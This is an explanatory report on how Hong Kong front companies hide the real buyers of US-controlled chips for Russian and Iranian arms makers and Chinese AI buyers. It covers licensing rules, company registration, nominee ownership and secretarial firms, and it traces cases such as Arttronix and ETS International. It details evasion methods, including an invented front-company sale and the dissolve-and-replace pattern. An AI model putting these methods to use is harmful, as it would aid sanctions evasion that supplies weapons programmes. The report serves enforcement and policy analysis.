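# Hong Kong as a base for front companies buying controlled chips

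## What a Hong Kong front company does in a chip purchase

A front company buys or ships goods in its own name to hide the real buyer. Companies registered in Hong Kong often play this role in the computer chip trade. The buyers behind them include arms makers in Russia and Iran, and firms in mainland China that want the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI). These buyers seek controlled chips, which require a government licence for certain countries, users or uses.

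Hong Kong has been a special administrative region of China since Britain handed it back in 1997. Beijing is responsible for its defence and foreign affairs, while the Basic Law, a Chinese statute that works as the city's constitution, provides for separate institutions in most other fields. Businesses register under Hong Kong's own company law. The city is also a separate customs territory, so goods driven the short distance to Shenzhen count as Hong Kong exports even though they never leave China. The Hong Kong dollar, which the city's monetary authority ties to the US dollar, moves abroad without the exchange controls that apply to mainland money. For US export controls, however, "China" has included Hong Kong since a change in US law in 2020. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note on the newest chip rules from the law firm Morrison Foerster,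 defines China this way.

### Licences, and how US rules follow a chip abroad

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Many sales need no licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on three things, which BIS's *What is a reexport?* sets out for companies abroad. The first is the item's classification. Sensitive goods appear on BIS's Commerce Control List with a code and a reason for control, while ordinary goods outside the list are classed as EAR99. The second is the final destination, which the seller checks against a chart of countries. The third is the end user and end use, which can override the other two, because a sale to a restricted user can need a licence even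 for an EAR99 item.

The licence requirement therefore depends on the whole transaction, not only on the chip. A microcontroller, the small processor that runs a washing machine, may need no licence for an appliance factory in Poland but need one for a missile plant in Russia. A front company gives the seller false information about where the chip will end up and who will use it, without changing the chip's classification.

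US export rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers items of US origin "wherever located". Sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and a Hong Kong trader who sends a US-made chip on to Moscow needs a US licence even though no American takes part in the shipment. An export that will pass through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the second. Complying with local law does not excuse the trader from the US rules.

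Chips made outside the United States can also fall under the EAR, because of either their US content or how they were made. A foreign product is generally covered if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to a country under the strictest controls, such as Iran. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip is also covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Few chip plants run without such equipment, so these rules cover a great many chips that have never been in the United States. BIS has written separate versions of the rules for Russia, Iran and advanced computing chips.

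The Russian version applies when there is "knowledge" that the chip is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, and one branch of the Iranian version works the same way. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask. But a seller who asked sensible questions and received plausible lies may not know where the chip is going. The front company does know, and it carries out the unlicensed re-export itself, in a city where US agents have no power of arrest.

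### The two lists

BIS also restricts specific buyers through its Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive specified goods without a licence. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a 2018 statute allows the agency to list foreign persons it considers a threat to US national security and foreign policy. In practice, a listing often amounts to a ban. When BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms on 23 November 2026, Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that applications to trade with them would probably fail.

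The weakness of a listing is that it covers only the company it names. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended that rule in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed firm's new subsidiary is not automatically restricted, although a seller who knows that the goods will go on to the listed parent still needs a licence.

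The US Treasury's SDN List (for Specially Designated Nationals) works mainly through financial restrictions. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Because most international dollar payments pass through banks in the United States, a listed company largely loses the use of the dollar. The Treasury does have an ownership rule in force, which extends the freeze to companies in which listed parties hold half or more. A buyer can be on both lists.

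### Two trades that meet in one city

The chips that reach Russian and Iranian weapons makers are mostly ordinary ones. Makers of cars, medical devices and household goods buy the same microcontrollers, signal processors and power-management chips, and sellers ship them to most of the world without a licence. Nearly a trillion chips are sold each year, and AI processors are a small percentage of them (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent to the United States. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a shared list of the goods Russia most needs for weapons, called the common high priority items, to focus enforcement. The list includes many ordinary chips.

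Such a count identifies the brand on a part but not who sold it to Russia. Who sold the parts is at issue in a Texas lawsuit, where Ukrainian citizens are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser over injuries from Russian air strikes. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves.

Drones link Iran's purchases to Russia's. In *Beneath the Harbor*, a report for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, Bickett (2024) describes Hong Kong companies shipping drone and missile components to Iran, which then supplies them to Russia and to armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. The foundation campaigns against the Hong Kong government and uses strong language, but US action supports the point about drones. In June 2024 BIS put three companies, including Duling Technology (HK) Limited, on the Entity List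 for procuring parts for the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia has used in Ukraine.

The other trade is in AI accelerators bound for mainland China. These are high-end processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, and they need a US licence to go there. The licence requirement still allows some sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company was starting up production of one model, the H200, for Chinese customers. But a buyer who cannot get a licence, or does not want to ask for one, has a reason to pay a smuggler. The sums are much larger than in the Russian trade. In one case that Gerut describes, US authorities allege that three men tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, and that 600 of the servers contained chips needing a licence for China. An order of that size attracts scrutiny,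 and the sale fell through because of one company's compliance checks.

A seller of ordinary chips can often ship to Hong Kong without a licence, so a front company there can give its true address and lie only about what happens to the chips next. An AI accelerator needs a licence for Hong Kong, just as it does for Shanghai, so an honest delivery address in the city would immediately alert BIS to the transaction. A Hong Kong company dealing in accelerators therefore has more to hide, or takes a role in which the goods go, on paper, to a third country. The choice of third countries has also narrowed because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as well, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients.

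### Front companies and shell companies

A front company hides the real buyer in a purchase. Writers on sanctions often use the term interchangeably with "shell company", which means a company with little or no staff, premises or business of its own. But a front company may have a warehouse, employees and years of honest trade, and may hide the real buyer in only a few of its orders.

Most shell companies are lawful and exist for ordinary reasons. A family may hold a flat through a company, two firms may set one up to own their joint venture, and a shipowner may put each vessel into a separate company so that a claim against one does not affect the others. An entrepreneur may register a name a year before opening for business. None of these companies needs an office or a payroll. In Hong Kong many of them use the address of a company secretarial firm, a business that forms companies and acts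 as their legally required secretary. An empty company at a shared address is therefore weak evidence that it is a front. But being empty also suits a front, because its owners lose little when the authorities find it. Shell companies "can easily change their names or use multiple corporate identities", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024).

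The technique is also used outside Hong Kong. In a Florida case that Gerut reports, prosecutors alleged that two men used a sham property company in Tampa as a front to send Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

### The parts in a sale

The following sale is invented. A Russian plant that makes guidance units needs 10,000 American-brand microcontrollers, which a distributor in Texas sells for $6 each. The plant's importer in Moscow asks a Hong Kong company, Example Trading Limited, to buy them. Example Trading orders the chips and tells the distributor that it supplies kitchen appliance makers in Asia. A second Hong Kong company pays the $60,000. The chips are flown to a freight agent's warehouse in Hong Kong and, some days later, on to Moscow, where the importer pays $150,000 for them.

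The distributor's file now contains a real customer and delivery address in Hong Kong, a real transfer from a Hong Kong bank, and one false entry, the sentence about kitchen appliances.

Example Trading is the buyer of record, or "purchaser" under the EAR. BIS defines the purchaser as the person abroad who has entered into the transaction to buy the item for delivery to its recipient. This role hides who wanted the chips. The distributor will compare its customer's name with the Entity List and the SDN List, and a company registered last spring will be on neither. If the Moscow importer had written to the Texas distributor directly, the distributor would have refused the sale because of the importer's address.

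Example Trading could go further and present itself as the end user, the person who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. That would hide both the user and the use, but it is riskier because a seller can ask a company that claims to build appliances to show its factory. In the case of the 750 servers, the authorities say the group faked the end-user certificates and pointed to phony buyers in Thailand.

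A reseller has no factory to show, and it has a legitimate reason to say little about its customers, since a supplier who knew their names could sell to them directly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), a guide for exporters filling in their declarations, accepts that a foreign distributor may refuse, for competitive reasons, to name its customers. According to the guide, an American seller shows diligence by asking but has no guarantee of an answer. Because honest wholesalers also withhold names, the seller has to identify a front company by weaker signs, such as the company's age or an order that does not fit its supposed business.

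Two other roles concern the movement of the goods. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives them, and may or may not be the end user. An intermediate consignee acts as an agent, taking possession of the goods along the way and delivering them to the ultimate consignee. A Hong Kong company acting as intermediate consignee hides the last leg of the journey. The papers may name a factory in Vietnam as the recipient, but the seller, who sees the goods arrive in Hong Kong, has no direct way to tell whether they leave for Vietnam.

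The freight agent can also be an intermediate consignee if it takes possession of the goods. It books the flight, stores the cartons and prepares the transport documents for the next stage. The onward shipment has new papers naming a different sender and recipient, so the Texas distributor would need both sets of records to connect it with the original sale, and it normally holds only one. The agent may be a conspirator, or it may know no more than the distributor does, since an agent that handles hundreds of consignments a week has little reason to open a box of microcontrollers.

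The last role is the payer, which hides where the money comes from. Roubles from a Russian bank would alarm the distributor, while dollars from a Hong Kong account look like a payment from any Asian electronics trader. In the invented sale, the payer and the buyer are different companies. A careful bank would treat that as a warning sign, but it also means that an investigator who finds one company still has to find the other. The EAR's definitions of the parties to a licence application do not include a payer. In 2024 BIS began to restrict companies that use certain Hong Kong addresses when they act as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. A company that only sends the money is none of these, although the EAR separately forbid anyone to finance a sale they know breaks the rules.

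## Forming, hiding and dissolving a company in Hong Kong

Example Trading Limited, the buyer in the invented sale, would have cost its owner HK$3,895 (about US$500) in government fees to form. The Moscow importer paid $90,000 more for the chips than the Texas distributor charged. Even after freight and the intermediaries' shares, a single order would cover those fees many times over.

### Requirements and fees

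To form a private company limited by shares, an applicant sends the Companies Registry an incorporation form, a copy of the articles of association (the company's internal rules) and a notice for the tax department's register of businesses. The Companies Registry's *Incorporation of a local limited company in Hong Kong* gives the normal waiting time as one hour for an online application and four working days for a paper one. The Registry provides sample articles, and an ordinary company's articles do not have to state its planned business.

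One person living anywhere in the world can found a Hong Kong company. According to the Companies Registry, a private company needs at least one shareholder and at least one director who is a person rather than a company, and the same person may be both. There is no minimum capital, so a single share worth HK$1 is enough. The company must have its registered office in Hong Kong. Its secretary, the officer who handles its official filings, must live there or, if the secretary is itself a company, have an office there. A sole director cannot also be the secretary, so a founder in Moscow or Shenzhen has to find someone local. Many use a company secretarial firm, which needs a licence.

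In practice, registering a company takes longer than an hour. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, gives a time of 48 hours. *Register a Company*, a sales page from the company-formation firm Get Started HK, quotes one or two business days. Hong Kong has a local residency requirement for the company secretary but not for directors or shareholders, so StateWatch is only partly right that there are no such requirements.

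The fees below come from the Companies Registry's *Price Guide to Main Services* (2025) and, for business registration in the year to 31 March 2027, from the Inland Revenue Department's *Business Registration Fee and Levy Table*.

| Step | Government fee |
|---|---|
| Incorporation, online | HK$1,545 |
| Business registration, one year | HK$2,350 |
| Annual return, on time | HK$105 |
| Change of company name | HK$295 |
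| Deregistration | HK$420 |

A company that files its annual return more than nine months late pays HK$3,480 instead of HK$105 and risks prosecution. An owner who plans to abandon the company within a year has little reason to worry about either.

Foreign companies have two other ways to set up in Hong Kong. A company that opens a place of business there can register as a "non-Hong Kong company", normally within ten working days. Since May 2025 a foreign company has also been able to move its legal home to the city and continue as a Hong Kong company. StateWatch sees the second route as an invitation to Russian businesses that want to leave less friendly countries, but does not say how many have used it.

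### What the register shows and leaves out

Anyone can search the companies register. A summary of a company's particulars costs HK$22, and a copy of its annual return, which names the directors and registered shareholders, costs at most HK$30. A registered shareholder may be a nominee who holds the shares for somebody else under a private agreement, and a director may also be a nominee who serves in name only. Both arrangements are lawful. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the public generally cannot see who benefits from the shares or whether a nominee holds them.

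A supplier who looks up a new customer may therefore find a real name without learning who controls the company. Bickett describes a Hong Kong company, Piraclinos Limited, that claimed to sell fertiliser and charcoal while customs records showed it sending millions of dollars' worth of chips to a sanctioned Russian firm. Its directors and owners changed often, and many were people in Cyprus and Central Asia. Bickett takes them to be stand-ins for the true owners. The frequent changes are consistent with that interpretation, but the register alone cannot confirm it.

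The register also shows fewer personal details than it once did. It used to show every director's home address and the full identity number of every director and secretary. Under rules the Companies Registry brought in between August 2021 and December 2023, the public instead sees a correspondence address and part of the number. The change has applied to newly filed documents since October 2022, and since December 2023 people have been able to ask the Registry to hide details in older ones. "Specified persons" can still apply for the full information. Lawmakers passed the provisions in 2012. The Registry defends them as a balance between privacy and public access, noting that by January 2013 the register held personal data on more than a million current and former directors.

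The privacy concern is reasonable, since most directors had done nothing to justify publishing where they lived. But withholding their home addresses and full identity numbers makes it harder to connect one company with another. Many people share a common Chinese name, and a home address or identity number was the easiest way to tell whether two directors were the same person. It is still sometimes possible to tell them apart, because the Companies Registry adds further digits when two directors have the same full name and the same partial number.

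Since March 2018, companies have had to keep a significant controllers register, which should name the real owner. It covers anyone who holds, directly or indirectly, more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The Companies Registry treats a share in a nominee's name as belonging to the person behind it, and only that person goes into the register.

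But the company itself compiles this register and keeps it at its own office or elsewhere in Hong Kong, without sending a copy to the government. It must take reasonable steps to identify its controllers, which can include writing to people who may know. If someone does not answer within a month, the company records this. Nine Hong Kong bodies, including the police, customs and the tax department, may inspect the register on demand to combat money laundering or terrorist financing. BIS and US distributors have no such right. A company that keeps no register faces a fine of HK$25,000 (about US$3,200), plus HK$700 for each further day.

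This system works well enough for an honest family company, because the owners have no reason to lie. In a front company, the person responsible for recording the owner's name works for that owner. An inspector who knows which company to visit may find a false or empty entry, and an investigator who has not yet identified the company has no central file to search. Registered non-Hong Kong companies do not have to keep the register.

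### Arttronix and ETS International

Arttronix International (HK) Limited, formed in November 2012, was an established dealer in components. Iran Watch's *Arttronix International (HK) Ltd* (2023) describes a catalogue that ran from capacitors and connectors to integrated circuits, and the company claimed to sell goods from American, German and Japanese manufacturers. On 2 March 2023 BIS put it on the Entity List for supplying, or trying to supply, goods covered by the EAR to PASNA, an Iranian company. The Treasury added it to the SDN List on 19 April, saying it had sold electronic components to PASNA, a supplier to Iran's military drone programmes. The same day, US prosecutors announced charges against PASNA's managing director.

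Bickett reconstructed the next year from filings at the Companies Registry. The company's secretary resigned two days after the Treasury's announcement. On 26 April the two owners, Li Jianwang and someone who shared his address in Shenzhen, resolved to cease business, and on 28 April the company asked the Inland Revenue Department to confirm that it did not object to deregistration.

Deregistration is the voluntary way to end a solvent company that has stopped trading. The owners need the tax department's consent before they apply. Arttronix received this consent on 15 January 2024, and Li applied to deregister the company on 1 February. On 24 April he filed papers for a new company, ETS International (HK) Limited, and the Registry approved it on 1 May.

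Li was the director of ETS but not its shareholder. The sole registered shareholder was a third person, whose home address was the Shenzhen flat that Arttronix's owners had given as theirs. Searching the register by director would not have connected the two companies, because the register's database did not include mainland Chinese identity numbers. Bickett found the link by opening the individual filings and comparing the identity numbers by hand. The shareholder's address, which the new privacy rules for directors' addresses had not hidden, also helped.

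Li did not have to break Hong Kong company law to do any of this. The Registry keeps an index of people whom courts have disqualified from serving as directors, but a US listing does not put anyone on it. The Treasury had listed Arttronix but not Li, and its ownership rule did not cover ETS because Arttronix owned no part of it. Even if the Treasury had also listed Li, it would still have needed to show that he really owned the shares held in another person's name, or else to list ETS separately.

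The United States had not sanctioned ETS or Li by July 2024, when Bickett published. The filings show that the director of a sanctioned company had a new one within about a year, but not that ETS sold anything to Iran. The suspicion that ETS took over the old business is based on the shared director, the shared address and the timing.

Arttronix was still on the SDN List, the sanctions list maintained by the US Treasury's OFAC, in July 2026, after it had stopped doing business. Speed Business Trading (Hongkong) Limited was dissolved in December 2021, 21 months before BIS put it on the Entity List for its part in buying goods for Iran's weapons programmes. Bickett could find no explanation for why it was listed after it was dissolved.

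An owner does not even have to apply for deregistration, because the Registrar can strike a company off the register. A 2019 Companies Registry notice dissolved a long list of struck-off companies on the day it was published. An owner can also change the company's name. In November 2022 GLTK Asia M6 Limited, a Hong Kong shipowner, became AM Asia M6 Limited. The old name contained the initials of Russia's largest leasing company, which the United States, the EU and Britain had all sanctioned that year. Renaming a company gives much weaker cover than forming a new one, because it remains the same legal person and the register keeps its former name.

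A replacement company does not have to be new, either. Radio Free Asia's *One US-sanctioned Hong Kong company disappears, another takes its place* describes an example from the security business rather than the chip trade. The United States sanctioned VPower Finance Security (Hong Kong) in June 2024 for allegedly escorting gold for Russia. The city's Security Bureau dropped VPower from its list of licensed armed escorts and soon licensed Horsemart Services, a company with HK$11,000 in registered capital. Horsemart had been formed in March 2022, and in July 2024 it had replaced two directors with holders of mainland identity cards, one of whom was also a senior officer of several affiliates of VPower's parent. It then won a HK$40 million government contract similar to one VPower had held. Neither company answered Radio Free Asia's questions, and common directors do not prove common ownership.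 But a supplier checking for newly formed customers would have found that Horsemart was already in its third year.

### Days to form a company, months or years to list one

US authorities take "months, if not years" to investigate and sanction a company, by Bickett's estimate, while forming a new one takes days. His clearest example is Sigma Technology Limited. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that the owners of Sinno Electronics, which was already on the Entity List, also controlled Sigma, and that Sigma was shipping far more to Russia than Sinno. BIS listed Sigma in February 2024, 18 months after that evidence became public.

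In another case, the Treasury sanctioned Triliance Petrochemical, a Hong Kong company that helped sell Iranian oil, in January 2020. By March 2023, the US government had issued ten more rounds of sanctions against its network, covering 31 Hong Kong companies. Some of those companies may have replaced ones already sanctioned, and others may have existed from the start but taken longer to find, but the totals do not show how many of each there were.

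Part of the delay is unavoidable, because an agency needs evidence about a company to restrict it and has to gather new evidence when a different company appears on the invoices. Bickett also blames thin staffing and the lack of a common process between BIS, the Treasury and the State Department. He wants the US government to list more of the individuals behind the companies, since they are harder to replace than the companies themselves. In StateWatch's sample of suppliers to Russia, most of the companies formed in 2023 and 2024 were still not sanctioned when StateWatch published in October 2025.

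The comparison between a week and 18 months, however, understates what a listing achieves. A new company has no bank account, record of past orders or distributor willing to ship. Its owner must obtain all of these again, and each involves somebody who may ask questions. Hongkong Himark Electron Model, which the Treasury sanctioned in September 2023 for supplying drone motors to Iran, lost its company secretary six weeks later and had not found another by the following summer. Its director had formed no other Hong Kong company in his own name.

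Banks can also react much faster than governments. On 18 April 2023 a newspaper linked a Russian resident of Hong Kong to DEXP, a company that Bickett accuses of evading sanctions. A week later HSBC released the life insurance policy that secured DEXP's credit. Bickett thinks the bank was probably ending its relationship with DEXP, though he could not confirm that it closed every account.

The Institute for Financial Integrity's *The Ghost in the Shell* (2024), an article written for banks, points out that the replacement for an exposed shell company often has the same owner or address. That was true of ETS. A bank or supplier has a fair chance of finding such a link if it compares people and addresses, not just company names.

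### How unusual Hong Kong is

Hong Kong is not exceptionally cheap or fast as a place to form a company. An old Companies Registry study of its fees found that forming a company cost slightly more in Singapore than in Hong Kong and far less in the United Kingdom, where it cost between £13 and £40. Those figures are long out of date, but they show that cheap incorporation was common policy well before the present sanctions on Russia. In 1994, Hong Kong took seven working days to register a company. Britain and Singapore also process most online applications quickly, and neither requires substantial capital from an ordinary private company.

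The rules about directors and secretaries differ more. Singapore requires at least one resident director. Hong Kong and Britain do not, and a British private company does not need a secretary either. The rules vary within the United Arab Emirates, because a founder can choose between the separate emirates and dozens of free zones, each with its own registrar and price list. A resident director gives the authorities someone to question, but that person can be a nominee too.

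Hong Kong currently requires companies to disclose less about their ownership than Britain, Singapore or the UAE does. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over a company. Singapore and the UAE require companies to report this information to a registrar but don't release it to the general public. Hong Kong only requires companies to keep it in their own offices.

Britain's experience shows that publishing company owners' names does not ensure that anyone has checked them. According to the UK government's paper *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the registrar spent years accepting and displaying what companies submitted, with only limited powers to protect the integrity of the register. The 2023 act of the same name widened the registrar's role and introduced identity checks for directors.

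Front companies also operate under all these systems. Bickett reports that Iran's financial networks use companies in Singapore and the UAE as well as Hong Kong. Iran Watch lists a Malaysian front company that was formed in 2018, helped an Iranian buyer obtain drone parts, and later dissolved, much as Arttronix did. Company law can explain why fronts in Hong Kong are cheap and hard to trace to the people behind them, but not, by itself, why chip buyers choose Hong Kong over Singapore, where forming a company is about as easy.

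### The case for easy incorporation, and the government's proposals

Quick registration lets a small business owner limit her liability, sign contracts and open an account without first paying a lawyer for weeks of work. Slowing it down would burden every founder and might not hinder front companies much. A front company that can earn tens of thousands of dollars on one order can afford a higher fee, and an owner in a hurry can buy a shelf company, which a formation firm has already registered and kept for sale. Get Started HK includes them in its packages. More reliable information about owners would do more against front companies than a longer wait, and would burden honest founders less.

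The Hong Kong government says it already has a sound system and is improving it. *Strengthening Hong Kong’s Status as an International Asset and Wealth Management Centre* (2026), a consultation paper published by the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau on 30 November, cites a 2019 review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The review found Hong Kong's regime compliant and effective overall. But the FATF tightened its ownership standards in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau accepts that the city's rules largely match the older version. The government first proposed that companies should open their registers of controllers to the general public, which went further than the present law, according to *At long last*, a note by the law firm OLN.

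Under the new proposals, companies, including registered non-Hong Kong companies, would have to report their controllers and any nominee arrangements to the Companies Registry. New companies would report on formation and have seven days to report later changes. Pycraft (2026), in *Hong Kong beneficial ownership consultation 2026*, objects that the public would see only whether a director or shareholder is a nominee, but still not the controller's name. Law enforcement officers could consult the full file for work against money laundering and terrorist financing, as could banks and certain professions when carrying out their own legal checks.

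Whether that is enough depends on who has to detect the front company. A central file would help Hong Kong's police and banks, and giving banks access could matter a good deal because a front company needs a bank account. But export checks are mainly the responsibility of sellers abroad, who would see only what the public can see. If a company had truthfully reported that its only shareholder was a nominee, a distributor could find that out, but would then have to ask the company who the real owner was.

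The Hong Kong Government's consultation on beneficial ownership transparency closes on 29 January 2027. The government is aiming for a bill in 2027 and the first of the new rules in about mid-2028 (*Government launches public consultation on enhancing beneficial ownership transparency*, 2026). Existing companies would then have six months to report.

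## The firms that supply a secretary and an address

The best record of who is behind a Hong Kong front company may be the customer file of its company secretarial firm, at least until the city opens its planned central register of company owners. Since 2018 the law has required these firms to find out who they are working for.

### What a secretarial firm sells

Every Hong Kong company must have a secretary. The secretary files the company's documents with the Companies Registry, keeps its legally required registers and makes sure it follows proper procedure, according to *What is a company secretary in hong kong*, a guide from Sleek, which provides secretarial services to companies. When all the directors live abroad, the secretary may be the only company officer whom Hong Kong officials can find in the city.

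According to the Companies Registry, a company's sole director cannot be its secretary or appoint as secretary a second company of which he is also the only director. A friend who lives in Hong Kong could serve without a licence, because only people who provide the service as a business need one. Founders without such a friend pay a secretarial firm to fill the post.

The Companies Registry requires a licence for most of the services these firms sell. They form companies, act as secretary or director, hold shares as nominees, and provide a registered office or a correspondence address. Many also help clients apply for a bank account. Once a company exists, most of the work is routine. The firm files an annual return, reports changes of director, and often keeps the register of significant controllers, which should name the real owner.

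The address is worth more to a front company than its price suggests, because it makes the company look legitimate. A supplier in Texas who looks up a new customer finds an actual room in an office building, where mail will arrive, though the client may never have been there.

Secretarial firms also appear in public filings. A company has 15 days to tell the Registry that its secretary has resigned, and a secretary that expects the company not to report this can file a notice itself. Researchers can use these filings to work out when a firm took on a client and when it dropped one.

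### Licences and customer checks

Hong Kong began licensing "trust or company service providers", the legal name for these firms, on 1 March 2018. The Registrar of Companies grants the licences, and the Registry's staff inspect the firms. A licence lasts three years, according to *Trust or Company Service Provider (TCSP)* (2022), a summary by the accountants' society SCAA. Banks, accountants and lawyers do not need one, the Companies Registry notes, because they have their own regulators.

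At the end of June 2026 the city had 7,412 licensees and 1,609,720 local companies (Companies Registry, 2026), or about 217 companies per licensee. The average licensee probably has fewer clients than that, because accountants, lawyers and companies' own staff also act as secretaries, but some have far more than the average. Entry to the trade is fairly easy. The Registry granted 760 licences in 2025, according to the government news report *Local firms hit record total of 1.55m* (2026), and another 333 in the first half of 2026. The number of licensees rose by only 192 in those six months, so about 141 must have left.

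The Companies Registry's *Guideline on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Financing of Terrorism* (2025) sets out what a firm must do before it takes on a client. The firm must identify the client and check the identity against reliable, independent documents. It must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the client, and take "reasonable measures" to verify who that is. It must ask the purpose of the business relationship unless this is obvious. If somebody signs on the client's behalf, the firm must also check that person's identity and authority.

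Many clients never visit the office. The Companies Registry (2025) asks firms to apply an additional safeguard for these clients, such as further proof of identity or a first payment from the client's own account at a bank that makes similar checks. A firm can skip this step if it has verified the client through a digital identity system that the Registrar recognises.

These checks could expose a careless front. If the Moscow importer in the invented sale signed up for Example Trading Limited in his own name, the secretarial firm would have a copy of his passport. If he sent a nominee, the firm would have to ask who the nominee was acting for, but it could start from a declaration by the client, including the client's own register of controllers. The guideline suggests comparing such a declaration with public information, but in Hong Kong that is a companies register that shows the nominee's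 name, so it may match a false declaration.

Example Trading can also easily answer the question about its purpose, because "trading in electronic components" truthfully describes both it and many honest companies.

Later checks are even lighter. The firm must keep its client information current, review high-risk clients at least once a year, and examine the transactions it carries out for its clients. But a secretarial firm mainly files forms and forwards letters. The client orders chips itself and does not have to show the firm those orders.

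### Whether foreign export controls count

Hong Kong law does not normally require a secretarial firm to take account of another country's unilateral sanctions. The guideline states this, but adds that a firm operating internationally should consider how such sanctions might affect it. Firms must screen for names on lists that the Hong Kong government publishes or the Registrar circulates. These lists derive from United Nations Security Council decisions, so a firm could pass an inspection without ever checking the Entity List or the SDN List.

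Weapons of mass destruction are an exception. A Hong Kong ordinance forbids anyone to provide a service that they believe or suspect, on reasonable grounds, may be connected to such weapons or the means of delivering them. The Companies Registry's *Requirements Relating to Financial Sanctions, Terrorist Financing and Financing of Proliferation* (2025) reminds firms that the financing of proliferation can involve dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A secretary who had reason to suspect that a client was buying guidance parts for a nuclear-capable ballistic missile could therefore break Hong Kong law by continuing to serve that client. The ordinance is much harder to apply to microcontrollers for a Russian artillery shell or an Iranian air-defence radar.

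Firms must also report suspicions of money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions violations to the Joint Financial Intelligence Unit. Under the guideline, a name's appearance on a sanctions list may be grounds for suspicion even if Hong Kong has not put the list into law. But the rest of that passage concerns Security Council lists, so it is unclear whether an American listing would count.

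In October 2025 the US Treasury reminded UN members that UN sanctions on Iran had come back into force, as Iran International reported. Even a full UN list of Iranian weapons makers would help a secretarial firm only if the firm knew who its client was buying for.

### Small penalties

The Registrar can publicly reprimand a firm, order it to correct its faults and impose a penalty of up to HK$500,000 (about US$64,000). Actual penalties are far smaller. The Companies Registry's *Highlights of Disciplinary Cases* include 23 decisions from July 2024 to February 2026, with penalties between HK$4,000 and HK$32,000 and a median of HK$10,000. The penalties total HK$317,000, less than the maximum for a single case. One firm paid HK$45,000 in April 2024, according to the registry's *Previous Highlights of Disciplinary Cases*.

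Six of the 23 firms had failed to check who really owned their customers, and five had skipped the safeguards for customers they had not met. Guoke (Hong Kong) Accounting Services had failed in both ways and paid HK$30,000. Other firms had no procedure for recognising politicians and senior officials among their clients, or had generally poor safeguards. All 23 cases concerned licensing or money-laundering rules rather than export controls, as expected, because the firms have no general duty to consider export controls.

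Courts have been just as mild with people who lie to get or keep a licence. According to the Companies Registry's *Prosecution Case Details* (2025), a magistrates' court fined one person HK$5,000 in October 2025 for a false or misleading statement on the form that asks whether somebody is "fit and proper" for the trade. The Registry secured another conviction for the same offence in November, with a fine of HK$3,000. Fines for working without a licence are higher, and the largest in the Registry's *Highlights of Prosecution Cases* is HK$51,000, which a court imposed on Great Rich Worldwide Limited in December 2020 along with a six-month ban from holding a licence.

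A small penalty may be fair for a small firm whose only fault is a missing written procedure, and a public reprimand can also drive away its clients. But penalties this small give a busy firm little financial reason to spend hours checking each new customer. A firm with 217 clients could recover the median penalty by charging each an extra HK$46.

### The sixteenth floor of the Ho King Commercial Center

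The Ho King Commercial Center is a 31-storey office block in Mong Kok, a crowded district of Kowloon. Secretarial firms on its sixteenth floor served companies supplying Iran's military for about a decade. The Wisconsin Project, which studies the spread of weapons technology and publishes Iran Watch, reconstructs their dealings in *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*.

In January 2024 US prosecutors announced charges against Emily Liu, a Chinese national also known as Liu Baoxia, and three others, accusing them of smuggling American electronic components to Iran through China and Hong Kong (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran*). The alleged scheme began in 2007 and involved thousands of items. Liu's customers included Shiraz Electronics Industries, which makes military radars and missile guidance equipment, and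 Rayan Roshd Afzar, which makes drone components. Suppliers believed they were selling to China, according to the State Department, as reported by CBS News. The United States has issued warrants for the four defendants and lists Kowloon among their known locations.

Three secretarial firms matter here: Hong Kong Vfon Business Technology, HK Jinzhong Business Group and Hongkong Tenyan Business Secretary. The Wisconsin Project names these clients:

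| Client | Secretarial firm | US action against the client |
|---|---|---|
| Raytronic Corporation | Vfon, from 2014 | SDN List, July 2017 |
| Raybeam Optronics | Vfon, from 2015 | SDN List, July 2017 |
| Innovia Electronic Technology | Vfon, from 2017; Tenyan, from 2021 | SDN List, October 2025 |
| Duling Technology HK | Tenyan, 2021 to 2023 | SDN List, February 2024 |
| Unico Shipping | Jinzhong, from 2024 | SDN List, June 2025 |
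| Micro Device | Jinzhong, from 2024 | SDN List, October 2025 |

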